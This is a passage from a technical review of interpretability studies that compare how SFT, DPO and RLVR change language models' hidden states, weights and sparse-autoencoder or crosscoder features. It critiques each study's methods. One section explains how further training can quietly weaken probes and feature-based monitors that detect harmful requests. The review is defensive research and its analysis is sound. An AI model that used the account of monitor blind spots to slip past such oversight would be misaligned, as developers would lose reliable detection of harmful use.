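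The pattern appeared in both families, in the middle layers as well as the last, and regardless of the number, length or source of the test texts. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's representations expanded and contracted again later in training, so a long run can have more than three phases. Li and colleagues' linear model produces a similar rise and fall when some tokens are much more common than others and the hidden state is narrow.

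To link the expansion to memorisation, they compared the Pythia models with a lookup program. For each token, the program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus, and predicts the token from what followed that run there. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the program and the model assign to answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In 72% of cases the matching run was at most four tokens long, so the score measures knowledge of short phrases rather than the ability to recite passages.

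This score peaked near the end of the expansion, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the gain in TriviaQA accuracy came afterwards, during the contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

Across checkpoints of the Pythia models, the correlation between SciQ accuracy and RankMe ranged from −0.64 to −0.89. Accuracy also rose while the rank was rising, so the correlation doesn't mean that a lower rank improves accuracy. Any measure that falls over most of a training run will correlate negatively with a skill that keeps improving.

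### Variance and importance

In OLMo 2, deleting the ten highest-variance directions hardly affected SciQ accuracy, while keeping only those ten ruined it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Pythia-1B:

| Directions in use | SciQ accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 0.838 |
| All except the top 10 | 0.849 |
| All except the top 50 | 0.835 |
| Only the top 50 | 0.318 |
| Only the top 10 | 0.225 |

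On SciQ, where each question has four options, a model that keeps only its top ten directions does no better than guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that a measure of geometry should cover all directions, as RankMe does, not just the largest few.

But the same result is a reason for caution about RankMe, which weights directions by their variance. If the variances of a 768-dimensional hidden state followed a power law with an exponent of 1, deleting the top ten directions would raise RankMe from 152 to 386, a change as large as the whole expansion during pretraining. In Pythia-1B, deleting the top ten slightly raised SciQ accuracy. Effective rank can therefore change a lot because of directions that hardly affect a task.

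### SFT, DPO and RLVR in one model

For the later stages, Li and colleagues used Tülu 3.1, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B and goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. RankMe rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a graph. It follows a single sequence of runs, so it can't show how much the changes would vary between seeds.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rank rises in SFT because the model memorises particular instructions and responses. To test this, they took OLMo 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same chat responses. Later checkpoints, which had a higher RankMe, fitted those responses better, but their loss on a second chat dataset levelled off or got slightly worse. Their win rate against versions tuned on the second dataset fell from 14% to 9%.

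This experiment varied the amount of pretraining, which also changed the rank before SFT began. It shows that heavily pretrained models are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data, but it doesn't test whether the increase in rank during SFT comes from memorisation.

For DPO, the suggested explanation is an analogy with contrastive learning, which trains an image model to tell matching pairs of images from non-matching ones and is known to raise the rank. The DPO loss can be written in the same form, with the rejected response as the non-matching example. However, contrastive losses for images usually push the representations of different images apart directly, whereas the DPO loss compares the probabilities of two responses to one prompt and does not directly separate the hidden states of unrelated texts.

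For RLVR, Li and colleagues link the falling rank to a loss of variety in the model's solutions. They measured variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of $N$ samples for a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

On AMC-23, a mathematics competition, the model had a higher pass@16 but a lower pass@256 after 2,400 steps of RLVR than the DPO checkpoint it started from. The comparison used 512 samples for each problem.

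A toy case with two problems shows how the order can reverse. One model solves each problem 2% of the time, while the other solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on both problems | 28% | 99% |
| 90% on one, 0% on the other | 50% | 50% |

RLVR could cause this loss of variety without lowering the effective rank. If it doubled the length of every final hidden state, all the logits would double, and a token that was nine times as likely as another would become 81 times as likely. The model's samples would become much more alike, but RankMe would stay the same because it ignores uniform scaling. Sampling from the RLVR model at a higher temperature, which shrinks the gaps between logits, would test this. If pass@256 recovered, the model would have become more confident without losing any solutions.

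### Falling rank and a CKA of 0.998

The fall in rank during RLVR seems to contradict *PRISM*, which found that CKA between models before and after RL stayed above 0.998 for three kinds of input. Before RL, the researchers had mid-trained each base model on about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text.

RLVR can lower RankMe while CKA stays close to 1. CKA multiplies the two models' variances together, so low-variance directions contribute almost nothing to it. If the variances of 768 directions follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the top ten directions account for 41% of the variance but 94% of the sum of squared variances. If RLVR only made the variances fall off slightly faster, with an exponent of 1.05, RankMe would fall by a fifth, from 152 to 122, but CKA between the two models would be 0.999. A few very large activations that the two models share could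 push CKA even closer to 1.

Results can also depend on how a study pools tokens. Li and colleagues measured only the last token, and CKA computed from averages over whole texts could miss a change there.

The two studies also examined different RL runs on different models, so the runs may have had different effects. Computing both measures on the Tülu checkpoints before and after RLVR, with the same texts and tokens, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

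RL can change a model's behaviour substantially even when CKA is close to 1. When *PRISM*'s mid-training data included science, RL raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by 17 to 28 points.

### Singular values and rotations in the weights

Comparing weights avoids the choice of test texts. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top$$

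The matrix multiplies its input's component along each direction $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and produces the result along the corresponding output direction $u_i$. Training can change the singular values, the directions, or both.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared released models with the models they started from. They measured the angles between the top singular directions before and after training, and the drift of the singular values:

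$$\text{drift}=\frac{\|\sigma_{\text{after}}-\sigma_{\text{before}}\|}{\|\sigma_{\text{before}}\|}$$

SFT rotated the top directions and shifted the singular values much more than RLVR did. The researchers conclude that SFT distorts a model's main structure, whereas RLVR makes its changes outside that structure.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, covered 29 training steps in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that both methods left the singular values almost unchanged. Their main measure, the cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training, was at least 0.9999 in every case. They also report the largest shift in any singular value as a percentage of the largest singular value. The table shows two of their model families. Both papers analyse the Qwen3-8B models.

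| Training step | Size of update relative to the weights | Largest shift | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: SFT | 0.290 | 8.63% | 0.99993 |
| Qwen3-8B: RL after SFT | 0.002 | 0.02% | 1.00000 |
| MiMo-7B: SFT | 0.189 | 1.60% | 0.99995 |
| MiMo-7B: RL after SFT | 0.003 | 0.03% | 1.00000 |
| MiMo-7B: RL from the base model | 0.002 | 0.02% | 1.00000 |

Zhu and colleagues found that SFT shifts the singular values more than RL does, and Qi and colleagues found that the overall shape of the list hardly changes. These findings are compatible because the singular values can drift while the cosine stays close to 1. If every singular value grew by 5%, the drift would be 0.05 but the cosine would still be exactly 1. Even when the changes are uneven, a cosine of 0.99993 means a drift of at least 0.012.

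The word "rotation" also has two meanings here. Zhu and colleagues measure how far the directions of the whole matrix turn. Qi and colleagues write the update $\Delta W$ in the starting model's own directions:

$$P=U^\top\,\Delta W\,V$$

The diagonal of $P$ rescales existing connections from $v_i$ to $u_i$. The off-diagonal entries, called rotation, connect $v_i$ to a different output $u_j$. Any remainder of the update lies outside the starting matrix's directions. Rotation makes up between 42% and 74% of the squared size of every RL update, and a similar share of most SFT updates. Because these are shares of the update, an update can be mostly rotation and still be too small to turn the whole matrix noticeably.

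To find out which part of each update matters, Qi and colleagues deleted the diagonal part and retested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. For 24 of the 25 training steps that had improved the average score by at least a point, the model without the diagonal part scored within 4.3 points of the full model. In most of these steps, the diagonal part made up about 1% of the update or less, so the deletion removed little.

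Only two SFT models had a large diagonal part, and they gave opposite results. For Qwen3-8B, deleting the diagonal lowered performance by 4.3 points, while deleting a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, deleting the diagonal lowered performance by 20.3 points, and deleting a random part lowered it by 5.0. Without its diagonal changes, this model often got stuck in loops of repeatedly reconsidering its answer, and the word "Wait" appeared 172 times per answer instead of 46.

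Stable singular values don't imply stable hidden states. For example, swapping a matrix's two outputs leaves its singular values unchanged but changes what the next layer receives. Qi and colleagues also found that the effective rank of the weight matrices barely changed. This is consistent with the changes in RankMe during the Tülu stages, because RankMe measures the spread of the hidden states, which also depends on the inputs and on all the layers together.

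### A difference in kind or in size

The papers do disagree about whether SFT and RLVR make different kinds of change. Zhu and colleagues argue that they do, and offer a theory based on how far one training step can move the model. If a policy-gradient step changes the output probabilities only slightly, it can change the weights only slightly, and a standard theorem then limits how far the top $k$ directions turn:

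$$\sin\theta\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

If the gap between the two singular values is 1, an update of size 0.1 can turn the directions by at most 5.7 degrees. This bound holds whichever loss produced the update, and it covers only one step of training, which takes hundreds or thousands.

In the Qwen3-8B pipeline, the SFT update was about 145 times as large as the RL update, which could account for much of the difference in rotation. Zhu and colleagues' results support this explanation, because models trained with the preference methods DPO and SimPO also had small rotations and stable singular values, although neither method is a policy gradient. A simple test would be to shrink the SFT update to the size of the RL update, add it to the base weights, and measure the rotation again.

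The learning rate also affects their comparison of the share of weights that stay exactly the same, which was 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT and 36% to 92% for RLVR. The bfloat16 format stores numbers near 0.1 in steps of about 0.0005, so a weight has to move by up to half a step before its stored value changes. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update. At $10^{-6}$, a typical rate for RL, moving half a step takes about 240 updates in the same direction, and at $5\times10^{-5}$ it takes five. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate for RL, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

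They also argue that the base model determines where RL changes the weights. Five RL runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, changed weights at many of the same positions. Of the positions that either of two runs changed in one layer's query matrix, 58% were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When the researchers rotated or reordered the weights of some layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance.

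The paper takes the drop in overlap after reordering the attention heads as proof that the model's geometry steers the updates. But reordering moves each head's weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if RL changed each head exactly as it would have without the reordering.

A training experiment gives better evidence. When RLVR updated only the half of the weights that contribute most to the top singular directions, the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. Updating only the small weights and those outside the top directions, about 70% of the total, gave a run that closely followed ordinary RLVR. This shows which weights can be trained effectively with RLVR, but showing that SFT differs would require matching SFT runs.

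### An apparent match between SFT and RL

The strongest evidence that the objective makes no difference comes from one pair of models in Qi and colleagues' study. The SFT and RL updates were nearly the same size, and their rotation parts had a cosine similarity of 0.98. In other pairs of models trained separately from one base, the cosine similarity was between 0.003 and 0.146. Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on the direction of the update when data and computation are matched.

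More likely, Qi and colleagues subtracted the wrong starting weights. Huan and colleagues trained both models from Qwen3-14B-Base, but Qi and colleagues list the starting model as Qwen3-14B, which Qwen's developers had already trained further. If they subtracted those weights, both "updates" contain the same large difference between Qwen3-14B and its base, plus a smaller contribution from SFT or RL.

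The numbers fit this explanation well. The RL update has a relative size of 0.0825, whereas most other RL updates from a base model have sizes between 0.001 and 0.005. The SFT update has a size of 0.084. If the shared difference makes up nearly all of the RL update, and SFT's own contribution is orthogonal to it, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{0.0825}{0.084}=0.98$$

The only other RL update of this size, 0.081, has a similar mismatch. Qi and colleagues list its starting model as Qwen3-8B-Base, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-8B. Zhu and colleagues also compared Huan and colleagues' models with Qwen3-14B-Base and found that 68.3% of the weights were unchanged after RL, but only 18.8% after SFT.

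The training wasn't fully matched either, because the SFT model learned from another model's solutions at a much higher learning rate. Recomputing the cosine with Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point would settle the matter without new training.

### Why stages can't isolate an objective

The Tülu stages differ in their data as well as their losses, so the results don't establish that supervised losses raise effective rank and rewards lower it. SFT covered many subjects, while RLVR used a much smaller set of prompts with checkable answers, and narrower data might lower the rank under any loss. The learning rate, the source of the responses and the number of updates also changed.

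The order of the stages is also a problem, because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. RLVR might lower the rank only because SFT and DPO had just raised it. Qi and colleagues found that RL updates after SFT were nearly orthogonal to the SFT updates, with cosines below 0.008, and slightly opposed to them in 6 of 12 cases. They attribute this to the starting point rather than the algorithm.

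A few released models help separate the effects of training order from those of the objective. MiMo's developers applied RL both after SFT and directly to the base model. The update was tiny both times, so its small size doesn't depend on SFT coming first. The direct run still raised the average mathematics score from 9.6 to 49.7.

*PRISM* also compared RL on models with and without mid-training. RL changed much the same weights in both cases, but it worked far better after mid-training. So the same pattern of weight changes can have very different effects depending on the starting model.

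Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. Deleting directions or parts of an update does test cause and effect, but it shows what a finished model depends on without showing which feature of its training produced it.

A controlled version of the last Tülu stage would start every run from the DPO checkpoint and use the same mathematics prompts and optimiser settings. One method would be RLVR, the second SFT on fresh correct answers from the current model, and the third SFT on another model's correct answers. Researchers would compare RankMe at equal KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, with several seeds for each method.

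If effective rank fell in all three, the narrow data would be the likely cause. If it fell in only the first two, that would suggest on-policy sampling was the cause. If it fell only under RLVR, the cause would probably be how RLVR weights its samples, including its use of wrong answers.

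## Individual features and tests of whether they cause behaviour

CKA, RankMe and the angles between weight updates measure how much a model changed, but they don't identify what changed. A model might have gained a feature for checking its arithmetic or only strengthened one it already had. Crosscoders list the features of two models side by side. Researchers can then remove or amplify a feature to see whether the model's answers change.

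### One set of features for two models

A sparse autoencoder describes the hidden states of one model. Separate autoencoders for two models would divide up the models' features differently, making the features hard to compare. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single set of features on both models.

Let $a^{(m)}(x)$ be the hidden state of model $m$ at token $x$. The crosscoder computes one activation $f_k$ for each feature from all the models together, then rebuilds each model's hidden state with that model's own directions:

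$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m W^{(m)}a^{(m)}(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat a^{(m)}(x)=\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k^{(m)}+b^{(m)}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $d_k^{(m)}$ is the feature's decoder vector in model $m$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive:

$$L=\sum_m\big\|a^{(m)}-\hat a^{(m)}\big\|^2+\beta\sum_k f_k\sum_m\big\|d_k^{(m)}\big\|$$

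A feature that helps to rebuild only the tuned model doesn't need a decoder vector in the base model. The relative length (norm) of the two vectors therefore indicates which model uses the feature:

$$\text{ratio}_k=\frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|}$$

A ratio of 0 means that only the base model has the feature, 0.5 means that both models share it, and 1 means that only the tuned model has it. With three models, each model's score is its length divided by the sum of all three.

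Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model using a million features. Only four to five thousand were specific to each model, and most of those were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models. But for a few thousand, which a count of model-specific features would miss, the two directions had a very low or negative correlation, perhaps because the tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

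Models can be compared even if they don't share weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B by matching their tokens. Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two model families differ in almost everything else too.

### Shared features that look new

The L1 penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1 to the base model's hidden state and a vector of length 5 to the tuned model's, in the same direction. Let its activation be 1 and $\beta$ be 2. For a true length $s$, the crosscoder chooses the decoder length $d$ that minimises

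$$(s-d)^2+2d$$

The best choice is $s-1$, which gives 0 for the base model and 4 for the tuned one. The ratio is 1, so the feature appears to exist only in the tuned model, although training merely made it five times as strong.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder represents one shared concept with a separate feature for each model. A shared feature with a decoder length of 4 in each model adds 8 to the penalty per unit of activation, and two separate features add 4 each, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one.

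To detect both problems, they scale a supposedly tuned-only feature to fit each model's hidden states as closely as possible:

$$c^{(m)}=\arg\min_c\sum_x\big\|c\,f_k(x)\,d_k^{\text{tuned}}-a^{(m)}(x)\big\|^2,\qquad \nu=\frac{c^{\text{base}}}{c^{\text{tuned}}}$$

A $\nu$ near 0 means the feature really is specific to the tuned model, and a $\nu$ near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The shrunken feature above has a $\nu$ of 0.2. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error distinguishes the two problems.

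In Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features per batch and sets the others to zero, did much better. It has no penalty on decoder length, and representing a concept twice uses up two of the limited number of active features.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added chat-specific features to the base model's hidden states, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest decoder ratios reduced this divergence by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the decoder ratio did not identify the more important half.

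Even the full set of features closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, so both crosscoders missed much of what chat-tuning changed. The choice of test texts also matters, because about 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and plain text would hardly activate them.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found another problem: model-specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific feature has to cover several things to be worth including. The model-specific features became easier to interpret when the researchers reserved some features for shared content and gave those a lower penalty.

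Neither fix works in every case. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known narrow behaviour. BatchTopK found a feature that affected the behaviour in four or five of the models, depending on its settings, and the method with reserved shared features did so in six. The paper's own method, which sets aside capacity for the differences between models, found one in all ten.

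The decoder ratio also doesn't measure what activates a feature. In crosscoders trained on many layers of one model, *fmxcoders* found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers, although only one or two layers drove each feature. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Determining whether a training objective creates representations or redirects them depends on this distinction.

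### SFT and RL in the same feature space

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare training objectives. The researchers trained SFT and GRPO versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on Huan and colleagues' 47,000 maths problems, then compared the models' middle layers.

Most features stayed shared with the base model, but SFT produced many with a ratio above 0.8, including some close to 1. RL produced few such features. Some base-model features also had decoder vectors close to zero in the SFT model. A three-model crosscoder showed the same pattern, as did a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

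The paper attributes these differences solely to the training method because both methods used the same problems. However, the comparison has the same confounds as Huan and colleagues' own. Only the SFT model was trained on Qwen3-32B's worked solutions, and its learning rate was fifty times higher.

The crosscoders used an L1 penalty, so some of the apparently new features may be old ones that SFT strengthened. Half of their training text was reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. These traces probably resemble the SFT model's training data more than the RL model's own solutions, which would make SFT's changes easier to find. The results still support the conclusion that these SFT runs changed the middle layer more than the RL runs did, but they are weaker evidence that SFT created many new features.

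Shi and colleagues also followed the features through training. They saved five checkpoints per run, trained a separate crosscoder on each, and listed the 50 features with the highest ratios. In SFT, many features stayed on the list from early in training. In RL, the lists for neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end. They conclude that features stabilise early in SFT, while RL keeps reordering them.

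This conclusion depends on matching features across five crosscoders. The paper notes that feature 2026 in one crosscoder may not correspond to feature 2026 in another, but it doesn't describe any step for matching features across the checkpoints.

Noise could produce the same result even with perfect matching. Suppose RL leaves every feature's true ratio at 0.50, and each crosscoder estimates it with a small random error. The top 50 would then be the features with the largest errors, and the list would change from one crosscoder to the next. An SFT feature with a true ratio of 0.9 would stay near the top. The RL lists might start to agree late in training because the real changes had become larger than the noise.

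Training two crosscoders with different seeds on the same RL checkpoint would test this. If their lists also had little in common, the turnover between checkpoints would not be evidence of reordering. Using one crosscoder for all the checkpoints, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) does for pretraining, would avoid the need to match features between crosscoders.

### Removing and amplifying features

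Shi and colleagues next looked for features that explain why RL on maths improves answers in other subjects. In each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token of these questions. Fifty features met the threshold on all five benchmarks in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 16 did in the 7-billion-parameter model.

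They removed these features from the RL models by setting their activations to zero, and amplified them in the base models by setting their activations to 3. The table gives the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points. They did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated gain if every wrong answer changed to another option at random.

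| Benchmark | Removed, 4B | Removed, 7B | Amplified, 4B | Amplified, 7B | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 | +33 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 | +25 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 | +25 to +33 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 | +33 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 | +33 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 | +33 |
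| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 | +100 |

The choice of questions almost guarantees the direction of these results. The selected questions are all ones that the RL model initially gets right and the base model gets wrong, so the RL model's score can only fall and the base model's can only rise. PIQA has two options per question, so changing any of the base model's answers makes it correct. The 28.2-point gain on PIQA therefore means only that the intervention changed 28.2% of those answers.

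A few gains, notably the 55.6 points on SciQ, are larger than random changes could produce. But a model's second choice is usually better than a random guess. Qwen2.5-7B answered 86.9% of all SciQ questions correctly before any RL, so almost anything that changed its answer might often have produced the right one.

Shi and colleagues don't report a control that removes or amplifies the same number of other features with similar activity. They also don't report how amplification affects the questions that the base model already answered correctly. If it made as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, overall accuracy wouldn't improve.

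It is also unclear whether the selected questions show generalisation. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% on CommonsenseQA before RL and 76.1% after it, so RL gave no overall gain on the benchmark that its selected questions come from. The 4-billion-parameter base model scored 20.1%, about the same as guessing among five options. RL raised its score to 50.5%, perhaps partly by teaching it to handle the question format. A feature for answering multiple-choice questions would meet all the study's selection criteria, since all five benchmarks are multiple-choice.

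The interventions show that the chosen features can affect answers. To show that RL specifically strengthened them, researchers would need to take the same measurements on an SFT model, preferably one about as far from the base model as the RL model is.

### Small changes in activations, large changes in features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks. A frozen sparse autoencoder, trained on the starting model, converted the hidden states from before and after fine-tuning into features. The table gives the cosine similarity between before and after fine-tuning, first for the raw hidden states and then for the features.

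| Fine-tuning task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool use (50 examples) | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that stable hidden states conceal a large change in meaning. But a cosine of 0.96 isn't especially close to 1. For two hidden states of equal length, that cosine means the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. A large component common to every hidden state could also keep the raw cosine high.

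The autoencoder magnifies some changes because each feature has a threshold. If a feature's threshold is 1 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its activation drops from 1.05 to 0. If ten features are equally active, and four of them switch off while four others switch on at the same strength, the cosine similarity falls to 0.6. Random changes of the same size might have a similar effect, but the study doesn't include a baseline that adds random noise to the original hidden states.

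One of the paper's more specific findings is weaker. At layer 22, four of the ten features that switched most often after sentence-inference training concerned computer code, which Chopra interprets as disruption of unrelated features. Ten features is a small sample, and Chopra doesn't report what share of all the features concern code.

Chopra also reports that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, citing 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these counts follow directly from the method, which takes the top ten features for each unusual direction of change and found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

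### Probes and monitors after an update

Developers can use probes or autoencoder features to monitor a model, for example to detect harmful requests. If they then train the model further, they will be using the monitor on hidden states that it wasn't built for.

A linear probe computes a score $w\cdot h+b$, so a change $\Delta h$ in the hidden state changes the score by $w\cdot\Delta h$. The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Gemma 3 1B has hidden states of 1,152 numbers. If one of them changes by 28% of its length in a random direction, the typical movement along a given probe's direction is only

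$$\frac{0.28}{\sqrt{1152}}\approx 0.008$$

or 0.8% of the hidden state's length. If training pushes directly along the probe's direction, the movement is the full 28%. Chopra found that real changes are far from random in the early layers, where a single direction accounted for 68–89% of their variance. In layer 22, the largest direction accounted for 17–33%.

This helps explain why some probes still work after tuning and others don't. Du and colleagues' truth direction worked almost unchanged in the tuned models, but the base model's refusal direction had little effect in the Instruct model, which had learned to refuse.

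Monitors that use autoencoder features also have a problem with thresholds. Lindsey and colleagues note earlier work in which autoencoders trained on a base model often transferred well to its tuned version. That is compatible with Chopra's results, because an autoencoder can rebuild the tuned model's hidden states accurately using a different mix of features, so a monitor that depends on one particular feature could still fail.

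Developers should therefore retest a monitor after each round of training, at the alarm threshold they actually use. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm threshold is 2. The monitor detects 84% of harmful requests. If training lowers every score by 1.5, it detects only 31%, although it still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones just as well. A test of ranking alone would miss this failure, and lowering the threshold would fix it.

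RL often changes hidden states less than SFT does, so monitors may be more likely to keep working after RL. But Chopra tested only SFT, and a small change along a direction the monitor relies on can impair it more than a large change along other directions.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) give evidence against using a plot of CKA by layer to tell where a model learned its new behaviour. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

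To find the important connections, they ran each fine-tuned model on a normal input and on one with the key words masked. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, they estimated

$$S_{u\to v}=\big|\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_{a_v}M(x)\cdot\Delta a_v(x)\big]\big|$$

Here $M$ is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong answers, and $\Delta a_v$ is how much masking changes the input $v$ receives from $u$. If masking moves that input by 2 units in a direction where $M$ changes by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect on $M$ is 0.6.

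The estimate is approximate, so the researchers also replaced the signals in the 400 highest-scoring connections with those from the masked input. Performance fell by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% when they did the same to 400 random connections. The chosen connections matter more, but random ones also have a large effect, so an intervention without a random control can be misleading.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers whose attention patterns changed most. Similarity to the starting model, measured by CKA, was lowest in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers describe the link between change and importance as weak, although they compare the two mainly through layer-by-layer plots.

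A component can be essential to a task yet hardly change during fine-tuning, because pretraining had already given it the right function. Scores for how essential a component is measure what the finished model depends on, not which of its changes improved it, so researchers have to undo a change to test whether it helped.

Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2. In one test on the 13-billion-parameter model, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. These effects are too small to support a firm conclusion, but they provide no evidence that the final layers, where CKA fell most, are especially important.

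In a separate experiment, LoRA weights were trained in only some of the layers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% on school maths problems after training on one block of middle layers, compared with 28% after training on all layers. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% after training on only the last fifth of its layers, compared with 19% for all layers. The best layers to train were therefore not the ones that ordinary SFT changes most.

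CKA plots also show cumulative change, because each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives. Suppose training changes the output of each of 25 layers by a vector of length 1. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the total change after the last layer has a length of about 5, and if they all point the same way, it has a length of 25. Similarity to the base model could therefore fall steadily towards the last layer even though every layer's output changed by the same amount.

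Researchers could locate a behaviour learned through SFT or RL by restoring the base model's weights one layer at a time and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. They could compare each result with the effect of a random weight change of the same size. Running this test on an SFT model and an RL model with similar accuracy would show whether the behaviour depends on changes in different layers in the two models, which CKA plots can't show.
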